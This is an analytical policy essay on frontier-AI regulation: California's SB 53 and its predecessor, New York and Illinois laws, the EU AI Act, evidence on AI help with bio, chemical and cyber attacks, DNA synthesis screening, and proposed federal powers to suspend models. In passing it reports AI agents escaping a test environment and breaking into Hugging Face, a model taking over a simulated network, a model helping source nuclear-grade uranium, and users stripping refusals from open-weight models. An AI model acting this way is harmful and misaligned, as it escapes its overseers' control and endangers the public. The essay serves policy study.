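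That concession matters because models keep getting better for the same amount of computation. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A developer that matches last year's dangerous model with less computation may stay below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold and its power to designate individual models make it less likely that such a model would escape the rules there. But the AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, so a model used only for research before release falls outside it. California, by contrast, requires large developers that assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models to send summaries of those assessments to the state.

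People who modify another developer's model also seem to fall outside the state laws. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so someone who downloads a very large open-weight model and removes its refusals with a little extra training would probably not qualify. The original developer would qualify, and its assessment should consider what happens when users remove the refusals, since the law's definition of risk includes harm that follows from deployment.

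Specialist biological models are harder to classify. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on viral genomes to propose new genomes would probably not meet that definition, however much computation its training used. The software that generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in 2022 almost certainly would not. If a language model operates such a tool for a user, the language model's developer may be responsible for assessing the two together, but only if the language model itself contributes materially to the harm.

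## How legislators have used the evidence

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about five months before Active Site published its laboratory trial. Legislators had to rely on benchmarks, demonstrations and AI companies' reports on their own models. They mostly described these sources accurately, but sometimes treated evidence of a model's capabilities as evidence of what a novice could do with the model.

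### The veto of SB 1047

SB 53 replaced a much stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took at least 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to adopt safety protocols before training. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offences.

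Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". In the passage the committee quotes, he named no study that would have satisfied him. The main trials at the time, RAND's and OpenAI's early studies of written plans, were too small to establish either danger or safety.

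Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might become just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computation threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The two bills differ much more in what they require, since SB 53 lets a company release a model it considers dangerous if it follows its own published policy. Newsom therefore probably cared more about how much the bill required of companies than about which models it covered.

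### The working group's evidence

After the veto, three academics led a working group at Newsom's request. It published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June that took account of public comments, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The group took no position on any particular bill.

The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* said that evidence of models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "for novices" had grown since the March draft. It supported this mainly with company statements and one benchmark.

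| What the group cited | Date | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rated weapons and cyber risks "Medium" | February 2025 | The company's judgement before the draft |
| Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stricter safeguards | February 2025 | A forecast made before the draft |
| OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats | April 2025 | A forecast based on the company's tests |
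| OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists | 2025 | The model's knowledge |
| Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards | May 2025 | The company's doubt about its own model |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold | 2025 | Help with cyberattacks |

The two statements from February can't show that the evidence had grown since March, and Google's warning wasn't about these weapons. The other three items support the narrower claim that the best models had become more knowledgeable about biology and that two companies had become less confident that their models were safe, but none shows that novices had become more capable. The group also reported that Claude Opus 4 helped users source nuclear-grade uranium, but this shows only that the model answered a request it should have refused, not that anybody could have obtained the material.

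Active Site later found no gain on the core laboratory tasks among novices who could use o3 and Claude Opus 4. The trial was too small to refute the working group, but its result is a reason not to assume that novices can do more whenever models score higher.

Elsewhere in the document, the group was more cautious. Following the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it classed AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as risks for which the evidence was unclear but growing. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought large-scale harm could come within months. The group called the evidence "inconclusive" and recommended policies that would produce more of it.

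It also argued that legislators should consider history, simulations and scientific reasoning as well as observed harm. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive damage. This is a good argument against waiting for an attack, but the analogy is imperfect. Physicists have a well-tested theory of how a bomb works, but no comparable theory links a model's score on a virology test to the chance that a novice will make a virus.

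### The studies behind SB 53

The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 cites separate evidence for biological, chemical and cyber risks. For biology, it describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, students using chatbots had identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and had received instructions on how to make them. The committee concluded that language models "could lower barriers" to sensitive knowledge. The exercise supports the claim that they could, but it can't show how much the chatbots added, because nobody compared them with the internet, as Peppin and colleagues had pointed out. The students also didn't try to carry out any of the instructions.

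As evidence on chemical weapons, the committee used the 2022 demonstration in which drug-design software proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. The committee correctly called them "potential" weapons. Nobody made the molecules, and SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover such specialised software, so the demonstration is weak evidence for this law.

The committee relied on the International AI Safety Report when it wrote that AI can find and exploit weaknesses by itself in cyberattacks. This claim has held up best. Seven months later, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network without human help.

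The committee also made a much stronger claim about biology, without citing a source. To explain how frontier models differ from search engines, it wrote that a model can "guide a user on how to manufacture a previously unknown pathogen with deadly capabilities". No published study had shown this. In 2026, Anthropic still judged its far more capable Mythos 5 to be below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, though with less confidence than before. The virology test would have been a better example of the difference from search engines, because o3 outscored experts who were allowed to search the internet.

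The act's own findings are more careful. For instance, legislators wrote only that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future.

### From July to September 2025

SB 53 changed considerably in its last two months in the legislature. Its July version appears in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the September analysis lists most of the later changes.

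| | Before the September amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out an attack or assisting in one | An attack without meaningful human oversight |
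| Assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of a model | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if someone is killed or injured |

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it cited no new study to explain the changes. If anything, the public evidence had become more worrying, since in July OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent its first "High" rating for biology and chemistry.

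The removal of the audits is especially hard to attribute to evidence. The committee had added them in July to follow the working group's advice on outside assessment, and acknowledged in September that they matched that advice. The higher revenue threshold also fits poorly with the group's work. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model.

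Three business groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made the same point about DeepSeek in a joint letter. They wrote that SB 53 ignored "the very real risks" from smaller developers. They wanted duties based on a model's risk, stronger trade secret protection and 60 days to correct violations, but they did not ask for proof of harm before any regulation. They considered even the reduced penalty of $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

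Two of the changes are hard to explain only as concessions to industry. Lowering the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 to 50 widened the law. The committee listed the new exclusion for publicly available information among the changes meant to satisfy opponents, but the exclusion also has some basis in the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk.

The narrower cyber clause also changed which evidence is relevant. RAND's trial of human hackers, published in 2026, measured the kind of assistance that the July version covered but the final clause does not.

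### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Date | Legislation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | RAND and OpenAI publish inconclusive trials of written plans |
| April to July 2025 | Working group publishes its final report | Companies report more capable models and add safeguards |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
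| February 2026 | | Active Site publishes its laboratory trial |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview takes over a simulated network |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| November 2026 | White House issues DNA synthesis rules | SecureBio and RAND publish their reanalysis of the Active Site trial |

The California working group described the bills then before the New York and Illinois legislatures as attempts to increase transparency about the most severe risks. Both states later copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, so their laws are based on much the same account of the danger as California's.

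New York's law also became milder before it was final. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the committee's September analysis. The final maximum for later violations is $3 million, a tenfold cut, the same as California's. MultiState attributes the final text to last-minute negotiations. New evidence about weapons is unlikely to have justified exactly the same reduction in both states.

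Illinois's governor signed SB 315 five months after the Active Site trial appeared. Legislators don't appear to have adjusted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in response, since it still has the same death threshold and the same phrase about expert-level assistance. But a legislator could have given the trial full weight and still voted for the law, because the trial did not rule out a modest gain from AI assistance and the law also covers cyberattacks, for which the evidence had become much stronger. Illinois also requires the yearly audits that California dropped.

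The EU acted first and had the least evidence. Recital 110, in the AI Act's preamble, lists lower barriers to developing weapons and help with offensive hacking among the possible systemic risks. It attributes these concerns to international approaches to AI, not to a particular study. This is a reasonable basis for paying attention to the risks, but not for claiming that models have already increased them. Evidence can play a larger part in how the Act is applied. Regulators can use benchmarks and other capability tests to decide which models should have the heavier duties, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the computation threshold.

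### Pannu's testimony to Congress

In December 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. She told members that AI uplift increases the number of people who could carry out a biological attack.

She relied on tests of models rather than trials with people. She cited models' success against experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench, but also reported that reasoning models had not yet beaten experts on Humanity's Last Exam, and that agents tested on BixBench, a computational biology benchmark, were still far from being able to work autonomously.

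These benchmarks support Pannu's more cautious statement that accurate biological information "could potentially" enable an attack, but they can't show how many more people are capable of carrying one out. She was also too general when she said that the latest language models refuse requests about biological weapons, since models still answer some harmful requests and users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

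Her recommendations didn't depend on a precise estimate of uplift. She wanted Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, the authority to define which specialised biological models are dangerous. She also wanted it to give CAISI money to track AI's biological abilities. Her other proposals were limits on access to a small class of pathogen data, better oversight of organisms designed with AI, and a law on gene synthesis. Companies could already share their safety tests with CAISI, but no federal law required them to.

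She addressed specialised biological models, which the state laws leave out because they cover only general-purpose models. The evidence that these specialised models are dangerous is thin, as she partly acknowledged when she described their significant limitations. It is therefore sensible to define the dangerous abilities and develop tests for them before deciding which models to restrict.

### How much evidence a law needs

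According to the committee's July analysis, critics argue that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The analysis responds with what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late for rules to work.

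Asking for demonstrated harm could mean waiting for an attack, which even Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. It could also mean asking for a trial that shows a substantial gain in what people can do. That is more reasonable, but such evidence is unlikely to appear unless someone sets out to produce it. A trial would need about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a success rate twice that of Active Site's control group. Active Site spent $1.9 million on a trial of 153 people. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, and companies would probably have replaced the tested models before it finished.

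How much evidence a legislature needs also depends on what the law does. A ban on releasing a model can destroy a valuable product, so a legislature should want fairly good evidence that the model is dangerous. Requiring developers to publish a safety policy costs them much less. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

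Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A law would prevent a company under pressure from quietly ceasing to publish its results, even if the law only repeated existing practice and, as opponents could object, produced little new evidence at first. The working group made a related argument from the history of the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking, but said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

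Supporters have a weaker case when they say that disclosure will supply the missing evidence. SB 53 requires companies to summarise their assessments but doesn't require a trial. The July version would also have made them explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, and how much time and access outside testers had before release. The final bill doesn't require companies to address reproducibility, and on outside testing it requires them to state only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

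The narrower definition of a reportable incident also makes it harder to learn from near misses, which are one of the few ways to learn about very rare catastrophes. Under the July version, a loss of control that caused only financial damage was reportable, so the Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified. Under the final law, an incident is reportable as a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

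The argument for disclosure therefore supports the policy the working group recommended more strongly than the law California passed. If legislators mainly want to know whether AI helps novices, they could get a better answer by making the largest developers pay for one independent trial a year.

### Regulating DNA synthesis instead

Another option is to regulate the supply of synthetic DNA. Companies make it to order from sequences that customers send them. They can check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Pannu calls this point the "digital-to-physical barrier", because a design on a computer becomes physical material there.

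The strongest reason for screening DNA orders is that the benefit doesn't depend on how much AI helps an attacker. Screening can stop a trained biologist who has never used a chatbot, as well as a novice using an open-weight model that no developer can monitor. The Active Site trial doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain DNA, because the researchers supplied it for the virus task. California legislators used the MIT classroom exercise to support a law on AI developers, but the paper on that exercise also recommends strict screening of DNA orders, alongside outside testing of models.

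The US health department first issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, long before ChatGPT. By 2024, the government was presenting screening as part of its AI policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI, to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology. The framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025, a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health-emergency agency.

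The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must generally refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

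Biosecurity experts gave the policy "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"). The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, though it wasn't entirely voluntary, since it was a condition of federal research funding.

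The new policy's biggest gap is that it covers only buyers with federal funding. A supplier with no such customers can ignore it, and private laboratories and individuals can buy from that supplier. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves older benchtop machines in use, and doesn't address ways of altering DNA without making it from scratch. Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

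NTI wants Congress to extend nucleic acid synthesis screening to every supplier by combining two existing bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The idea has unusually broad support. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) attributes this partly to national security concerns in both parties and partly to the industry's wish for legal requirements. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Researchers and former White House officials signed it too, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

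AI companies have an obvious interest in rules for another industry, but the letter was also signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would bear the cost. These manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support the rules, because those that screen their orders currently compete with companies that save money by not screening.

Universal screening would still be imperfect. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to suppliers that screen, a dangerous order could get through at up to 28% of companies. The paper therefore also calls for policies that make it hard for an attacker to tell which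 companies those are. AI biological design models may produce sequences that screening software fails to recognise, so NTI wants NIST to test the software against AI-designed sequences.

Pannu and the AI companies that signed the letter don't treat DNA screening as a reason to stop testing AI models, and Gronvall calls it one tool among many. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. For biological attacks, DNA screening is easier to justify than most duties on AI developers, because the justification doesn't depend on estimating how much AI helps attackers. It does nothing about cyberattacks or most chemical weapons, so it can't replace the broader state laws.

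## Proposed government powers to stop a model

California's law can let a company release a model that it considers dangerous. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a model. The government has already done so without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models until 1 July, nearly three weeks later, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Some of the proposals would therefore limit an existing power as well as create a new one.

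### Why a stop order needs stronger proof

A mistaken stop order does far more harm than a needless report, because everyone who relies on the model loses access to it, including vaccine researchers and security teams looking for flaws in their own systems. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that need a model to keep operating.

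If dangerous models are rare, most of the models a test flags may be harmless. Suppose that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag leads to a published report or a further test, but not if it leads straight to a shutdown.

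Whether a temporary suspension is worth its cost depends partly on when the harm is likely to occur. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use it to cause $100 billion of damage. Suspending it for 45 days would cost users about $1.2 billion and prevent about $250 million of expected damage. If the whole 2% chance fell within those 45 days, the suspension would prevent $2 billion of expected damage and be worth the cost. It could also be worth the cost if the developer used the time to fix the problem permanently. This is a reason to reserve temporary orders for imminent risks and to tell the developer what would end the order.

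### What each proposal would allow

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and defines imminent as "present or impending".

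The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

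Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test ask whether the official's reasoning was defensible, even if they would have reached a different conclusion.

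The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), US House bill H.R. 9917, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step, but only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds, such as interference with a shutdown instruction or a loss of control, qualify even if no one is hurt.

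*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must base an order on what has already happened. That makes an order easier to justify. But if a model reliably gave a terrorist good advice, the government could not use the power until after the attack, and then only if it could treat the model's help as unintended conduct that caused the deaths.

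The Senate draft from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

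Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but no agency could suspend one on its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes these terms, which Politico first reported in October. The draft is not public, so its exact wording is uncertain.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, as reported | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
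|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred | A model the government judges unsafe | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act |
| Required likelihood | "Foreseeable and material", and "present or impending"; no percentage | None, since the incident has happened | Not reported | Foreseeable and imminent; no percentage reported |
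| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Government, with a challenge in court | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Weapons named | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | None in the trigger | Biological and nuclear threats, according to Cruz | Biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Independent evaluation | Licensed evaluators for the largest developers | None | Under negotiation | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
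| State law | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No general override | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides much the same duties as the FRONTIER Act |

### Which weapons count

Anthropic's draft bill reportedly lists three risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) give the same list, although both may rely on Politico's account. The draft itself probably omits chemical weapons, because Anthropic also left them out of the June 2026 policy framework behind it. That framework prioritises biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research.

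Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. A contagious disease fits that description better than a chemical does. But in the historical record Gupta and colleagues used, every chemical or biological plot with 100 or more casualties was chemical. Anthropic's own CB-1 threshold also covers both chemical and biological weapons. Under the draft as reported, a judge apparently could not stop a model for helping someone plan a nerve-agent attack, even one certain to kill hundreds of people.

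The FRONTIER Act names the usual weapons and, unlike California's law, adds "cyber weapon". Helping a human hacker could therefore count, so trials like RAND's would provide direct evidence. The bill also replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer might argue that help is publicly available if anyone can get it from a downloadable model. The bill's separate exclusion for public information, like California's, applies only if the information comes from a source other than a foundation model, but the weapons clause has no such limit.

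In the AI Kill Switch Act, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities appear only among the factors for deciding which companies to cover.

### An evaluator's report without a laboratory result

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 novices to plan the production and release of a dangerous virus. Half have only the internet, and half also have a new model with its safeguards off. Experts judge 2 of the 100 internet-only plans workable, and 20 of the 100 written with the model. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 26. Nobody has tested whether novices could carry out any of the plans.

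The evaluator has just described the risk, so the developer could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

Whether the model's help is material depends largely on what share of people with a workable plan could carry it out, for which there is no laboratory result. If 10% could, the model would raise a novice's overall chance of success from 0.2% to 2%. If only 0.1% could, the chance would rise from 0.002% to 0.02%. Both gains are tenfold, but the first is 100 times larger in absolute terms. The developer would cite the lack of a clear gain in the Active Site trial, and the evaluator could reply that the trial was small and tested models that are now out of date.

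The developer would also point out that the public version has filters, which the evaluator had switched off. This is a good answer if the filters work, but it does not address theft of the model. The FRONTIER Act directs evaluators to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the developer could cite the model's value to medicine.

"Imminent" is the hardest requirement to meet. If it describes the attack, the evaluator cannot meet it, because there is no sign that anyone is preparing one. If it describes the risk, a dangerous model already on sale is enough. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "present or impending catastrophic risk" fits the second reading better. The developer would object that this reading makes almost every dangerous model on the market an emergency, but it would still exclude a model that was years from release and securely stored.

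The same report could lead to different results under the four proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that the risk was imminent. Otherwise it would recommend corrections in its regular report, and the developer would have 14 days to respond. The plans might well be enough for the Secretary to justify a provisional order, but a final order would be harder to justify. A restriction on detailed virology help would be easier to defend than a full suspension.

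Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge, who might want more than expert ratings of written plans. The standard of proof has not been reported. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply, because no incident has occurred. The effect of the Senate draft cannot be predicted without its text.

A laboratory trial would help, but one as long as Active Site's would outlast a provisional order, so evaluators would need to start well before anyone considered an emergency order. Evidence from real users could arrive sooner, for instance if the developer found someone following one of these plans or getting past the filters.

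### Speed, error and useful research

Supporters of a power to stop models argue that ordinary lawmaking is too slow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted mandatory testing and thought more aggressive regulation might become necessary. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act emphasise that it concentrates on the largest developers and leaves smaller innovators alone, according to a release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The emergency power is broader than that suggests, because it covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

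President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Others doubt that the powers go far enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the Act's strongest provisions apply only to risks above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, so a model that would probably help someone kill 20 people would stay on sale.

Over-blocking is a serious concern in biology because the same answer can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by allowing an order to cover only certain users, purposes or ways of accessing a model. The Secretary could, for example, restrict advanced virology help to verified laboratories. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the response to be proportionate to the incident. Neither bill guarantees that an official will choose the narrower order, and an official who fears being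 blamed for an attack has a reason to choose a broader one.

Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would have mixed incentives too. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but a false alarm is not among the listed grounds for revocation. That encourages caution, but the developer hires the evaluator, which may encourage leniency.

Orders to stop a model would have the least effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions, but it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. It would probably not bind someone running a copy at home. The useful time to intervene with these models is before release, when evidence can come only from tests and forecasts.

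### Secret evidence

A public stop order should explain why the model is dangerous, but the best explanation may include a workable attack plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could remove hazardous details from a published order if it described what it had removed and why. The developer would see everything the Secretary had relied on. Because outside scientists would not see all of this material, they might be unable to judge whether an order was well founded.

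The bill gives developers similar rights to redact the public versions of evaluators' reports. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce could inspect the original. In its framework, Anthropic proposes that evaluators comment publicly on whether a developer's redactions are justified. In the example above, an evaluator could safely publish the number of workable plans, the confidence interval and the novices' backgrounds without publishing any plan.

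### Developers' influence on the drafts

Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, which is a reason to read the details closely. The draft's casualty and damage figures match California's, so they don't obviously favor the company. The requirement for a judge's approval and the ban on action by other agencies more clearly benefit Anthropic, especially after the suspension in June, but they would also protect every other developer from a politically motivated order.

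The draft also seems narrower than the options in Anthropic's framework. As reported, it allows the government to stop a model only for an imminent risk. Anthropic's options included blocking a new model if its developer had not completed a required evaluation, or if an evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the framework "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

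The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity clause, which would stop the president and all federal agencies from using other laws to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not clearly prevent another suspension under export controls if the government gave a different reason.

### The dispute over state laws

Disagreement about state laws may affect these bills as much as the evidence on weapons does. The original FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Supporters want one national standard because differing state rules are costly to follow.

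Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft that became the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state laws made it harmful on balance. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In its framework, Anthropic says that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes there. It is hard to judge whether Anthropic's own draft meets that condition without seeing the text.

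### Status in December 2026

None of the four proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released a full text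 by late November.

The AI Kill Switch Act was before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes structured testing but defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ends when an agent escapes that environment.

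The Senate negotiators do not appear to have published a text, and Anthropic's proposal remained a private draft. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state rules. Any bill that does not pass before 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.
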